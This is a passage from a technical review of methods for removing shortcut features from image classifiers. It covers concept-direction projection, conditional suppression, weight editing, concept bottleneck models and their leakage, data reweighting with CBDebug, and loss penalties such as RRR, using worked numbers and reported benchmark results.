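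A network that classified faces as male or female showed more damage. Shirt collars were common in the men's photographs and rare in the women's, so the network used them as a shortcut. Its average probability for "female" was 0.49. Adding the collar direction at layer 10 lowered this to 0.06, and projection raised it to 0.60, well above the original value. Heatmaps suggest that the direction also included uncovered ears, which often appear in the same photographs as collars.

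The direction came only from photographs of men and worked poorly on photographs of women. In one woman's photograph, the collar became more important after projection, and the correction mostly affected the eyes and hairline. The share of the network's errors that P-ClArC fixed was larger than the share of correct answers it made wrong. But overall accuracy fell because the network started at 94% accuracy, with far more correct answers than errors.

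### Suppressing only when a condition is met

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption that other concepts lie at right angles to v. If it held, v·a would be nearly the same for all clean images. They computed directions from pairs of images that differed only in the confounder, which should have favored the assumption, but v·a still varied considerably among 500 clean images. In the skin photographs, the direction for "light reflection" responded strongly to pale skin and white patches, features that could matter for the diagnosis.

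Reactive ClArC (R-ClArC) suppresses confounders only for images that meet some condition. The network first makes an ordinary prediction, then a rule lists the confounders to suppress for that image. If the list is empty, the prediction stands. Otherwise, the activations pass through the projection and the head runs again on the result.

To suppress several confounders at once, the method uses

a′ = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z)

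The columns of V are the concept directions, and z is the mean of examples that contain none of the listed confounders. The inverse corrects for overlap between directions, so the projection subtracts any shared part only once.

Bareeva and colleagues describe five possible conditions:

| Condition | When suppression acts |
|---|---|
| Predicted class | The network predicts a class linked to the confounder |
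| Presence | A linear classifier detects the confounder in the internal numbers |
| Relevance | An attribution method indicates that the confounder contributed to the prediction |
| Strategy | The prediction belongs to a cluster that someone has already judged invalid |
| Expert's decision | An expert inspects the explanation and switches suppression on |

They tested the predicted class, presence, and a combination that required both. Their presence detectors were 89% to 100% accurate on held-out images. For the skin photographs, they suppressed plasters, pen marks and reflections in three networks. Accuracy on images without these confounders was as follows:

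| Network | Uncorrected | Always suppress | If class predicted | If confounder present | If both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |

Conditional suppression avoided most of the damage, but no version removed much of the shortcut. In ResNet18, the confounders' share of heatmap relevance fell from 9.1% to 8.2% with constant suppression and to 8.3–8.6% with the conditional versions.

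The team also pasted a reflection onto every test image. In ResNet18, suppression conditional on the predicted class raised accuracy from 50.1% to 59.5%, but the presence condition lowered it to 46.2%. In VGG16, constant suppression raised accuracy from 20.1% to 56.8%, more than the class condition (47.7%) or the presence condition (27.6%), both of which leave the shortcut in place when they fail to trigger.

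The contrast was sharper on an artificial dataset of cartoon birds. The researchers put a green box into a third of the training images of one type of bird and labelled those images as the other type. ResNet18 then scored 98.8% on birds without the box and 12.1% on birds with it. With suppression applied only when the box was present, it scored 97.6% and 97.0%, respectively.

Constant suppression gave 100% accuracy on birds with the box but only 40.1% on clean ones, the same scores a network would get by assigning every bird to the first type. In VGG16, it had the opposite result, with the scores of a network that assigns every bird to the second type. The conditional versions kept VGG16 accurate on clean birds but did not improve its accuracy on birds with the box.

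Another version had ten types of bird, and ten background objects that appeared with only one of those types. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on birds with these objects fell from 97.0% to 1.5% or less after every kind of suppression. That type differed from three others only in its beak, so the head may have had little valid evidence left, or the directions may have overlapped with the beak. R-ClArC applies a bad projection less often, but does the same damage each time.

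### Editing the weights

Another approach changes the network's response to the confounder without using a concept direction. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, start from at least one image with the confounder and a cleaned copy of it. A layer with weights W turns an input k into the output Wk. If k* is the layer's input for the flawed image, the edit makes the layer respond to k* with the output it produces for the cleaned copy. The new weights are

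W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The columns of K are the inputs the layer normally receives, and the matrix C = KKᵀ summarises them. An optimiser finds the column vector Λ. For any other input k, the output changes by Λ times the number k*ᵀC⁻¹k. This number is close to zero when k has little in common with k*, so most other images should be almost unaffected.

Earlier editing methods usually changed the last convolutional layer, but Yang and colleagues found that the best layer to edit varies between networks and tasks. To find it, their method gradually blends the flawed image into the cleaned one and attributes the change in prediction to the features of each layer. It then weights these attributions by the direction in which an edit would act, and picks the layer with the largest result. It repeats this selection after each round of editing, and stops when the two images get nearly the same prediction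 or when overall accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount. The top choice was the best layer for 80% of the ResNets and 50% of the EfficientNets, though the team tested only a few of each.

They compared the method with both original ClArC methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They had put a logo on half of the training images of one class. In the table, the last two columns cover that class only:

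| Method | Cleaned images used | All classes | Class without logo | Class with logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | – | 94.0% | 94.4% | 100.0% |
| P-ClArC | 20 | 88.3% | 16.9% | 17.1% |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 92.4% | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| Weight editing | 1 | 92.9% | 94.3% | 96.2% |
| Weight editing | 20 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.4% |

A small gap between the last two columns suggests that the network no longer uses the logo. P-ClArC nearly closed the gap, but only because the network could barely recognise the class. A-ClArC left a gap of 2.6 points and reduced accuracy on images without the logo by about 18 points. Weight editing with 20 images almost closed the gap and maintained accuracy.

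The results on skin lesions were similar. The uncorrected network scored 61.5% on images of harmless lesions without coloured patches and 87.5% on those with them. A-ClArC, using 20 cleaned images, gave scores of 54.5% and 59.5%. Weight editing, using ten cleaned images, gave 61.0% and 62.5%.

These comparisons favour weight editing, but they aren't conclusive. Twenty examples are few for estimating a concept direction, and ClArC might do better with hundreds of yes-or-no labels. Making cleaned copies also takes work. For the skin photographs, someone had to cover each patch with skin from elsewhere in the image, and for a tissue slide they would have to change the tint without changing the cells. Weight editing also achieved less on Waterbirds, a dataset where the background is a shortcut for the type of bird. Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.9% to 69.2%, still far below the overall accuracy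 of 87.7%.

### Choosing a method and noticing damage

| Method | What the developer needs | Training | Extra work for each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-ClArC | Confounder labels for examples of one class | None, or the head only | One projection |
| A-ClArC | The same labels and the training data | The head | At most one projection |
| R-ClArC | The same labels and a rule or detector | None | The check, and a second run of the head when it triggers |
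| Weight editing | One or more pairs of flawed and cleaned images, and data for checking accuracy | A short optimisation of selected layers | None |

A projection takes very little computation to run. If the head starts with a linear layer, the developer can merge the projection into that layer by replacing its weights w with (I − vvᵀ)w and adjusting its constant term. Most of the work is in getting the labels, finding the right layer and retraining the head.

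For a confounder that is either present or absent, such as a plaster, R-ClArC is a sensible first choice because it leaves most clean images alone. It suits a colour cast less well because every slide has some tint, and if pink is associated with healthy tissue and purple with cancer, neither colour is neutral. P-ClArC or A-ClArC with a retrained head works better there. Weight editing is attractive when good cleaned copies of the images are easy to make.

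Developers can predict some of the damage before they apply the projection. If clean examples vary widely along v, the projection will erase whatever causes that variation. A close match between v and the average features of a class also suggests damage. In one network trained on the ten types of bird, the cosine similarity between an object's direction and the average features of a type reached 0.90.

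After the correction, the developer should look for lower accuracy on clean examples, predictions concentrated in one class, and heatmaps in which valid features have lost relevance. The developer should also measure accuracy separately for each class, because a concept can be a shortcut for one class and valid evidence for another. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises horses by the striped hurdles they jump over. Suppressing the hurdles may also suppress stripes, which the network needs to recognise zebras.

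The same could happen in pathology if a network had a third class for badly stained slides. The tint would be a shortcut for cancer but a proper reason to reject a slide. A presence condition would not help, since the tint is present in both cases. Suppressing the tint only when the network predicts "healthy" or "cancer" would protect slides already classified as badly stained. But if the tint led the network to classify a badly stained slide as cancer, suppression would remove the evidence needed to correct the mistake.

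## Restricting the model to features an expert accepts

A feature constraint gives the head only the features an expert has approved. For the tissue slides, these might be the size of the nuclei and how tightly the cells are packed. But the network has to measure these features itself, and its measurements can also encode the tint.

A strict constraint is easiest to apply when the raw data already mean something to the expert. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) uses medical records, where each feature is a code for a diagnosis or a drug. The user starts each concept with one code. The algorithm then proposes others one at a time, favouring those that would improve predictions and that the user seems likely to accept. For the concept "anxiety", a clinician would accept the code for generalised anxiety and reject the one for insomnia,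 even if insomnia made the concept more predictive. The concept counts as present when the record contains any accepted code, so anyone can check what it measures. Lage and Doshi-Velez tested this method only with simulated users. Image models have to learn their concepts because a single pixel means nothing to a pathologist.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first scores each concept in a list, then predicts the class from those scores alone. The output is still h(g(x)), but each number from the extractor g is now the score for one concept. The head h is usually a single linear layer. It multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds up the results, so an expert can see how much each concept contributes to the score for each class. The developer can forbid a concept by setting its weights to zero.

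*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the paper that named the design, predicted the severity of arthritis from concepts such as bone spurs. It compared three ways of training. The head can learn from the true concept labels, from a finished extractor's scores, or jointly with the extractor. Joint training has a setting that trades concept accuracy against task accuracy. All three methods were about as accurate as ordinary networks.

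This training requires every training image to be labeled for every concept, and few datasets have such labels. Newer models find or define their concepts without them, commonly using image patches or text.

**Patches.** PIP-Net learns a set of recurring visual patterns called prototypes. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes a version with 768 of them, which classifies an image as follows:

1. At each location in the image, the network computes how well the local patch matches each prototype.
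2. It rescales the matches at that location so that the prototypes compete, and each patch ends up belonging mostly to one.
3. For each prototype k, it keeps only the strongest match anywhere in the image, sₖ.
4. The score for a class is the sum of wₖsₖ over all prototypes, where wₖ is that class's weight for prototype k. No weight can be negative, so a prototype can only add evidence for a class.

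The developer shows an expert what a prototype stands for by displaying the training patches that match it best. However, *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) notes that users often cannot tell what concept a PIP-Net patch represents. A colour cast would be especially difficult, because a patch of purple nuclei shows the tint and the cells together, and the expert can only accept or reject the whole patch.

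*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) introduces Post-hoc CBM, a method for converting a trained network into a bottleneck model. The method freezes the network's feature extractor and assigns each concept a direction c in its activation space. An input with activations a gets a score of a·c / ‖c‖² for that concept. The direction can come from a probe trained on example images or from CLIP, a vision-language model that maps images and phrases into the same space, so encoding the word "stripes" gives a direction for stripes without labelled images. A linear head with few non-zero weights then learns to classify from the scores.

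A model restricted to eight concepts that dermatologists use separated malignant from benign skin lesions with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. On everyday photographs in 100 classes, 170 concepts were too few, and accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. CLIP's text concepts raised accuracy to 60.0%, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialist terms such as "blue-whitish veil".

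The paper also offers a hybrid that recovers most of the lost accuracy, reaching 68.0% on the same photographs, by adding a second predictor that uses all of the extractor's numbers. This defeats the constraint, because a cue the expert has excluded can still affect the decision through that predictor.

### How an excluded cue gets through

Even without a bypass, permitted concepts can carry a forbidden cue, which researchers call leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In task leakage, a concept's score contains information about the class that the concept itself does not contain. In inter-concept leakage, the score for one concept contains extra information about another, as when a score for large nuclei also reflects the tint.

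To see how a head could use this, suppose the extractor again produces tumour evidence t and colour k, and the expert approves two concepts whose directions are slightly inaccurate. The score for "large nuclei" is t + 0.1k, and the score for "crowded cells" is t − 0.1k.

| Slide | Large nuclei | Crowded cells | Difference × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinted: t = 2, k = 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Clean: t = 2, k = 1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1 |

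The last column is the colour. A linear head can compute it from two approved concepts, and training will favour the weights that do so because colour predicts the label so well. If the model instead recorded only "yes" for each score above 1 and "no" otherwise, both slides would get two yeses and the head could not recover the colour.

Yes-or-no concepts do leak less in practice. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measured almost no leakage in models that pass on yes-or-no concepts, and more in models that pass on graded scores. But the yes-or-no models were often much less accurate:

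| Dataset | Yes-or-no concepts | Graded scores | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (bird species) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part (objects and their parts) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet (objects and their parts) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes. A classifier given the true concept labels reached about 12% accuracy, so most of the graded models' accuracy must come from information that the labels don't contain. A developer who saw only the graded models' 75% accuracy could easily conclude that the 40 concepts were enough.

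A yes-or-no concept can still respond to the wrong feature. Alshami and colleagues measured how much of each concept's heatmap fell on the part of the image that the concept names. With one common attribution method, the share was 26% to 40% for the birds and only 6% to 7% on Pascal-Part. Another method gave 53% to 68% for the birds, so the exact figures mean little, but the shares were low on both object datasets with either method. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) had already reported that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. If a detector for large nuclei actually responds to purple, approving that concept lets the model use the tint.

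A further problem with text concepts is that meaningless directions can give similar accuracy. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) showed this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* by replacing the concept directions with the same number of random ones. Each random score is a different mixture of the extractor's numbers. With enough mixtures, the head can recover the original numbers, much as enough equations determine the unknowns.

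They also trained concept directions on images that looked unlike the task's images, then classified simple coloured shapes into 36 classes. The learned head reached 100% accuracy, but applying the correct rule for combining the concepts to the same concept scores gave 21%. The concept scores were often wrong, and the head had learned to decode them anyway. An expert who deletes the word "purple" from a text model may therefore remove very little of its information about the colour.

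One way to detect leakage is to retrain the model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. If the model still predicts the class well, its concept layer must be passing on information other than the concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this test and a second that replaces the model's concept scores with the correct ones. Its own model showed no leakage, while an earlier model trained without concept labels leaked strongly through its continuous scores.

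### Deleting concepts without retraining

A bottleneck can include a shortcut until someone removes it from the list of concepts. *AnyBottle* (2026) selects concepts to match the decisions of an existing network, and the paper acknowledges that the bottleneck will reproduce any shortcut the network relies on. The advantage is that the shortcut may then appear as one item in a short list.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the effect of deleting a misleading concept from a model. They built ten tasks in which one class always appeared with a misleading concept during training. For example, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, but no test photograph of a table did. Setting the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero, and doing the same in the other tasks, raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%. Rescaling the remaining weights as well raised it to 75.0%. Retraining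 on images from the test setting, which a developer would not normally have, gave 85.9%.

The rescaling restores the class's total weight from before the deletion. If "table" had weights of 6 for dog, 3 for wood and 1 for legs, deleting dog reduces the total from 10 to 4. Multiplying the remaining weights by 2.5 gives 7.5 for wood and 2.5 for legs. Without this step, other classes would outscore "table" simply because it had less evidence to add up.

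In a second test, 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers saw the ten most heavily weighted concepts for a class and chose which to delete, without knowing what the shortcut was. They removed between three and four concepts on average and took 34 seconds per task. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, whereas deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. So people could quickly pick out misleading everyday concepts, at least when looking at one class at a time.

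Deleting concepts can also severely reduce accuracy on some groups of images. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports that removing the background concepts from a model trained on these images, without retraining it, raised accuracy on landbirds over water by 40 percentage points. It also lowered accuracy on waterbirds by 23 points over land and 53 points over water.

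These changes suggest that the model now classifies most birds as landbirds. If "water" supplied most of the evidence for waterbirds, removing it leaves their scores below the classification threshold even when the bird is clearly visible. The same problem arises after a projection in an ordinary network. Retraining with only bird concepts raised accuracy in the worst groups by 6 to 13 points.

### How CBDebug retrains the model

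When the model is retrained on the same pictures, the background still predicts the class, so the model will learn to use any trace of it left in the permitted concepts. CBDebug, introduced in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025), therefore uses the expert's choices to change the training data as well as the concept list.

**Removal.** The expert looks through the model's concepts and ticks those that should not matter. The developer removes them from the head.

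The original extractor scores every training image on each concept the expert ticked. If the expert ticked "beach" and "forest", each image gets two scores, v, for how strongly those concepts are present. A few ticks therefore give a rough record of the confounder across the whole dataset, without anyone labelling individual images.

**Reweighting.** The aim is to give each image a weight such that, in the weighted data, v no longer predicts the class y. The developer makes a second copy of the list of pairs (v, y) and shuffles the classes in it at random, which breaks any link between them. A small classifier then learns to tell shuffled pairs from real ones. Let η be its estimated probability that a pair came from the shuffled list. The image's weight is

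u = η / (1 − η)

Suppose a pair makes up a fraction p of the real list and q of the shuffled list. The best possible estimate is η = q / (p + q), so the weight is u = q / p. A pair that occurs less often in the real data than it would by chance gets a weight above 1.

If two classes are the same size and the background matches the class 95% of the time, each of the two common class-background pairs makes up 47.5% of the data and each of the two rare pairs makes up 2.5%. After shuffling, each of the four pairs makes up 25%.

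| Pair | Share of real data | Share after shuffling | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, such as a waterbird over water | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.475 = 0.53 |
| Rare, such as a waterbird over land | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.025 = 10 |

Multiplying each share by its weight gives 0.25 for every pair, so the background no longer says anything about the class.

The method doesn't reach this ideal on real images, because the concept scores are an imperfect measure of the background. Enouen and Galhotra list the average weights that one user's choices produced on Waterbirds, where landbirds are also far more common than waterbirds. The last column applies q / p to the true group sizes:

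| Group | Training images | Average weight | Weight needed to break the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird over land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbird over water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbird over land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbird over water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The weights weaken the link between background and class but don't remove it. Before weighting, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds were over water. With these average weights, the shares are about 61% and 12%.

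A few images with very large weights can make training unstable, so CBDebug also augments the data by editing the common images. To get each image's probability of being edited, the developer subtracts its weight from the largest weight, scales the differences to lie between 0 and 1, and usually squares them. In the two-class example, this probability is 1 for the common pairs and 0 for the rare ones.

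For PIP-Net, the edit pastes patches that match a ticked concept into the photograph. For a text model, it blends the photograph with a generated picture of the concept, keeping 75% of the original. For example, adding bamboo to a photograph of a waterbird over water without changing its label makes bamboo a less reliable sign of a landbird.

The developer then retrains the model on the edited and weighted images. This updates the whole network for PIP-Net but only the linear head for Post-hoc CBM.

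### What six users achieved

Six computer science graduate students each reviewed both kinds of model on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which the shortcut is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. The researchers trained three copies of each model and gave each copy to two students. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The standard deviations are over the three copies for the original model and over the six students' sessions for the rest.

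| Version | Post-hoc CBM (text) | PIP-Net (patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% ± 3.0 | 71.9% ± 2.7 |
| Removal alone | 13.9% ± 15.8 | 74.4% ± 2.2 |
| Removal and plain retraining | 33.2% ± 6.4 | 72.5% ± 1.0 |
| Reweighting without augmentation | 55.6% ± 15.2 | 74.2% ± 4.8 |
| Augmentation without reweighting | 25.9% ± 11.4 | 75.5% ± 2.9 |
| CBDebug | 51.9% ± 16.2 | 79.4% ± 4.3 |

CBDebug also raised average accuracy, from 63.5% to 73.6% for the text model and from 92.3% to 93.7% for PIP-Net.

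Removal alone hurt the text model and slightly helped PIP-Net. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the number of concepts explains the difference. The text model used roughly 10 to 30, compared with around 100 to 200 in PIP-Net. A dominant shortcut had therefore left little room for valid concepts in the text model, and removing it left the model little to base its decisions on. The outcome of removal also varied greatly between sessions, with a spread of 15.8 points around an average of 13.9.

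Background concepts returned when the text model was retrained without CBDebug after users had removed them. Its five strongest concepts for waterbirds included "water", and its five strongest for landbirds included "bamboo". After CBDebug, all ten concepts described features of birds, such as "duck-like body" and "olive crown". This is encouraging, but a text concept's name is weak evidence of what it measures, and the model still did much worse on its worst group than on average.

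The text model's gain came from the reweighting. Adding augmentation lowered its average result slightly, by much less than the 16.2-point spread, although it helped in the other three combinations of model and dataset. A spread that large is a concern for anyone who would run the procedure only once. The PIP-Net gain of 7.5 points is smaller but varies less. On MetaShift, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.5% to 89.3% for the text model and from 52.4% to 57.3% for PIP-Net.

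The choice of model also mattered more than the correction. PIP-Net did better on its worst Waterbirds group before any correction than the text model did after CBDebug.

The main earlier method of this kind, ProtoPDebug, collects the patches the expert has rejected and penalises the extractor whenever a prototype responds to them. In this comparison it made almost no difference to PIP-Net, which scored 71.6% on the worst Waterbirds group and 52.4% on the worst MetaShift group. Unlike CBDebug, ProtoPDebug does not change the link between background and class in the training data, so other background prototypes can still be useful. Enouen and Galhotra could not apply ProtoPDebug to the text model because that model's extractor stays frozen.

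Learning from Failure, a method that needs no expert, uses the way training proceeds to guess which images contradict a shortcut. It raised PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy to 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift. CBDebug scored 4 points higher on Waterbirds but only about 1 point higher on MetaShift, where the gap is smaller than the spread between sessions, so the expert's time added little there.

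Average agreement between users about which PIP-Net patches to reject was 98% on Waterbirds and 82% on MetaShift. For the text concepts, it was only 51% and 45%. None of the tasks needed specialist knowledge, so pathologists judging unfamiliar patterns may well disagree more.

The Camelyon17 slides would be harder in other ways. The shortcut and the label agree on 98% of slides, so each rare slide where they disagree would ideally get a weight of 0.25 / 0.01 = 25, and eight such slides would count as much as 200. A large network can memorise eight slides whatever their weight. Retraining only a small linear head would reduce that risk if the frozen extractor already measures the tissue well.

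### Feedback from a language model

For the text models, Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the users with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model. Given the task and each concept's name, it classified the concept as spurious or not, and it rejected more concepts than the users did. With this feedback, CBDebug reached 58.3% ± 6.0 on the worst group in Waterbirds and 87.5% ± 2.8 on MetaShift, close to the results with human feedback.

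The saving in labour allowed a test on CelebA, the celebrity portraits. The task was to separate blond from dark hair, with the person's sex as the shortcut:

| Version | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% ± 0.8 | 8.7% ± 0.9 |
| Removal alone | 19.9% ± 9.1 | 6.5% ± 9.1 |
| Removal and plain retraining | 79.9% ± 0.9 | 22.2% ± 5.9 |
| Reweighting without augmentation | 73.9% ± 5.4 | 53.3% ± 5.3 |
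| CBDebug | 68.7% ± 4.1 | 51.3% ± 3.9 |

This time the correction raised worst-group accuracy by 42.6 points but lowered average accuracy by 7.5. Reweighting alone did better on both measures, so the blended pictures probably did more harm than good here. After CBDebug, "male face" no longer counted towards dark hair and "dark colour" did, but, worryingly, so did "granite", "mirror" and "house".

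On skin lesions, where the shortcuts included rulers, ink and gel bubbles, the original text model had an AUROC of 0.39, worse than guessing. CBDebug raised it to 0.58 ± 0.12, which is still far too low for medical use.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening in Black Box*, delete concepts without judging what they mean. They build a bottleneck copy of an ordinary network for the classes it most often confuses. An algorithm deletes the concepts that contribute most to errors on validation images, and the original network is then trained to imitate the edited copy. Accuracy rose by at most 2.64 points. The imitation step is useful because it transfers the correction to a network with no bottleneck. But the algorithm selects concepts that cause mistakes, and a shortcut mostly produces right answers on validation data from the same hospitals as the training data, so an expert would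 still have to choose what to delete.

### Giving priority to trusted features

A list of approved features can omit relevant ones even when every item on it is valid. For instance, a network trained to diagnose chronic lung disease used a narrowed windpipe, a relevant sign that most clinicians would leave off such a list. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, cite this case to argue for a looser constraint, in which the model may learn unknown features but must prefer the trusted ones.

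Their simplest example has a trusted concept C, such as bone spurs, an unknown but valid feature U, and a shortcut S, such as the type of scanner. The true answer is C + U. In the training data, S always equals C, so the prediction (1 − t)C + U + tS is perfect for any value of t. Ordinary training with a penalty on squared weights settles on t = 0.5, because splitting the weight of 1 equally between C and S lowers the sum of squares from 2 to 1.5. When the scanner changes and S no longer equals C, the prediction is wrong because half the weight that belongs on C is on S.

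The first of their two methods trains a bottleneck model on C alone, then trains a second model to predict the remainder. Here the remainder is U, so S does not help the second model predict it. The method fails if S is also correlated with U, because S then helps predict the remainder.

The second method trains both parts together. It adds a penalty, called EYE, that charges more for untrusted features. If θ꜀ holds the weights on trusted features and θₓ the weights on everything else, the penalty is

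J = ‖θₓ‖₁ + √(‖θₓ‖₁² + ‖θ꜀‖₂²)

where ‖θₓ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖θ꜀‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. In the example, θ꜀ is 1 − t and ‖θₓ‖₁ is 1 + t when t is between 0 and 1. The penalty is 2.41 at t = 0, 3.08 at t = 0.5 and 4 at t = 1, so training prefers the solution that ignores the scanner.

Wang and colleagues tested both methods on photographs of 200 bird species. They added noise to the images and linked the noise level to the birds' attributes, to imitate species that are hard to photograph.

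| Model | Accuracy with the shortcut | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Trusted concepts only | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| All features, no priority | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| Trusted concepts, then the remainder | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| EYE penalty | 76.0% | 75.2% |

Both methods mostly avoided the shortcut and kept the accuracy that the strict bottleneck lost. They still beat the alternatives when the team replaced many of the trusted concepts with random noise, so the expert's list doesn't have to be perfect.

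The guarantee depends on two assumptions, that the shortcut does not affect the trusted concepts and that it adds no predictive information beyond what those concepts provide. A developer who has not identified the shortcut cannot check either assumption.

The tissue slides would violate the second condition. If the approved cell features are right 95% of the time and the tint matches the diagnosis 98% of the time, the tint adds a lot of information about the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues also set the penalty as high as possible without making validation accuracy significantly worse than an ordinary network's. On validation slides with the same tint, a model that ignored it would be less accurate, so this rule would lead to a weaker penalty and allow the model to use the tint again.

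A test on chest X-rays had this problem. The task was to detect fluid in the lungs, the shortcut was the patient's sex, and the trusted features came from a network trained to recognise an enlarged heart. All the methods got worse as the link between sex and illness weakened and then reversed. The EYE penalty did best throughout, but the model still depended on the shortcut.

### Reserving a place for a concept

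When the developer knows the confounder, another option is to decide in advance where the network will store it. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, add a term to the training loss that pulls the internal vectors of labelled examples of a concept towards a chosen axis. The term is 1 − z·v, where z is an example's internal vector, scaled to length 1, and v is the axis. It is zero when the two point the same way. A second term keeps the vectors of different examples from crowding together. After training, the developer knows which direction represents the concept without having to search for it.

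They tried this on a toy network that compresses a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstructs it. They anchored red to the first number, using about 83 labelled examples out of 96,064. Projecting out that number's axis raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to 0.28, about the error expected from returning mid-grey. Lime, purple and cyan were unaffected.

To remove red permanently, they set the weights into and out of that axis to zero. This also destroyed cyan, because the network could also use the axis for other colours. They then trained a version with extra terms that push all examples off the axis early in training, before the pull on red takes over. With the axis reserved for red, zeroing the weights raised the error for red to 0.34 and left the other colours intact.

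Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks for each experiment and reported one chosen for how selectively the intervention worked, so these results favour the method. The accompanying post, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, lists open questions about larger networks, including whether information could bypass the reserved axis. The experiment also did not involve a shortcut. A pathology network trained this way could keep the tint on one axis, but the head would learn to rely on that axis while it was available, and deleting the axis would leave the same badly set threshold as any other removal.

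## Adding a penalty to the loss

A loss penalty leaves the structure of the network alone and changes what training favours. The developer trains or fine-tunes the network on

L = L_task + λR

Here L_task is the usual loss, R measures how strongly the model relies on something the expert has ruled out, and λ sets the weight of R in the total loss. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training. Suppose for simplicity that the task loss in the Camelyon17 example is the share of errors. A network that uses only colour has a loss of 0.02, and one that uses only tissue and gets 95% right has a loss of 0.05. The tissue network has the lower total loss only if λR adds more than 0.03 to the colour network's loss.

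The methods differ mainly in how they measure R.

### Penalising gradients inside a mask

The gradient of a network's output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as that pixel changes. In the method that Ross and colleagues introduced, usually shortened to RRR, the expert supplies a mask A for each image, with a 1 for every pixel that should not matter and a 0 elsewhere. The penalty is

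R = Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)²

where xₙ_d is pixel d of image n and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives to class k. An image without a mask adds nothing to R, so the expert can mark as many or as few images as time allows. The penalty shrinks gradients in irrelevant places but does not enlarge them in relevant ones. Ross and colleagues chose this because even relevant pixels should have small gradients when the model is far from changing its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large they ought to be.

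Besides the digits with grey patches, the original tests included images of 5 by 5 pixels. The network could classify these by checking whether the four corners had the same colour or whether three pixels in the top row all had different colours. It learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the other rule. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough when every training batch included marked images.

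Another test added measurements of iris flowers to tumour data, so that the flower measurements revealed the diagnosis. The uncorrected network's accuracy was 92% with the flower measurements and 81% without them. With a penalty on those measurements, the network's accuracy was almost the same in both cases.

Ross and colleagues also gave a procedure for when an expert cannot say beforehand which inputs are irrelevant. The developer trains a network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients, trains a second network with a penalty on those inputs, and repeats. The expert then picks the network that relies on the most sensible inputs. On the digits, one repetition was enough to recover normal accuracy. All of these experiments used very small networks, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units.

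*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) divides this kind of correction into four steps: selecting examples, explaining the predictions, obtaining feedback and revising the model. RRR can use other attribution methods in the second step. Contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), one of the six methods the paper compares, replaces the gradient with an estimate of the marked region's whole contribution. It carries two running totals through the layers, one for the marked region and one for everything else, and penalises the marked region's total at the output. If the output is 2x₁ + 3x₂ and the marked input x₁ is 5, the gradient for x₁ is 2, but CDEP penalises its contribution, which is 10.

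### Penalising a direction instead of a region

Both methods need a mask, but a colour cast affects the whole image, so the mask has to cover all of it. The penalty then applies to sensitivity to the nuclei as much as to the stain, so it doesn't train the network to rely on one rather than the other.

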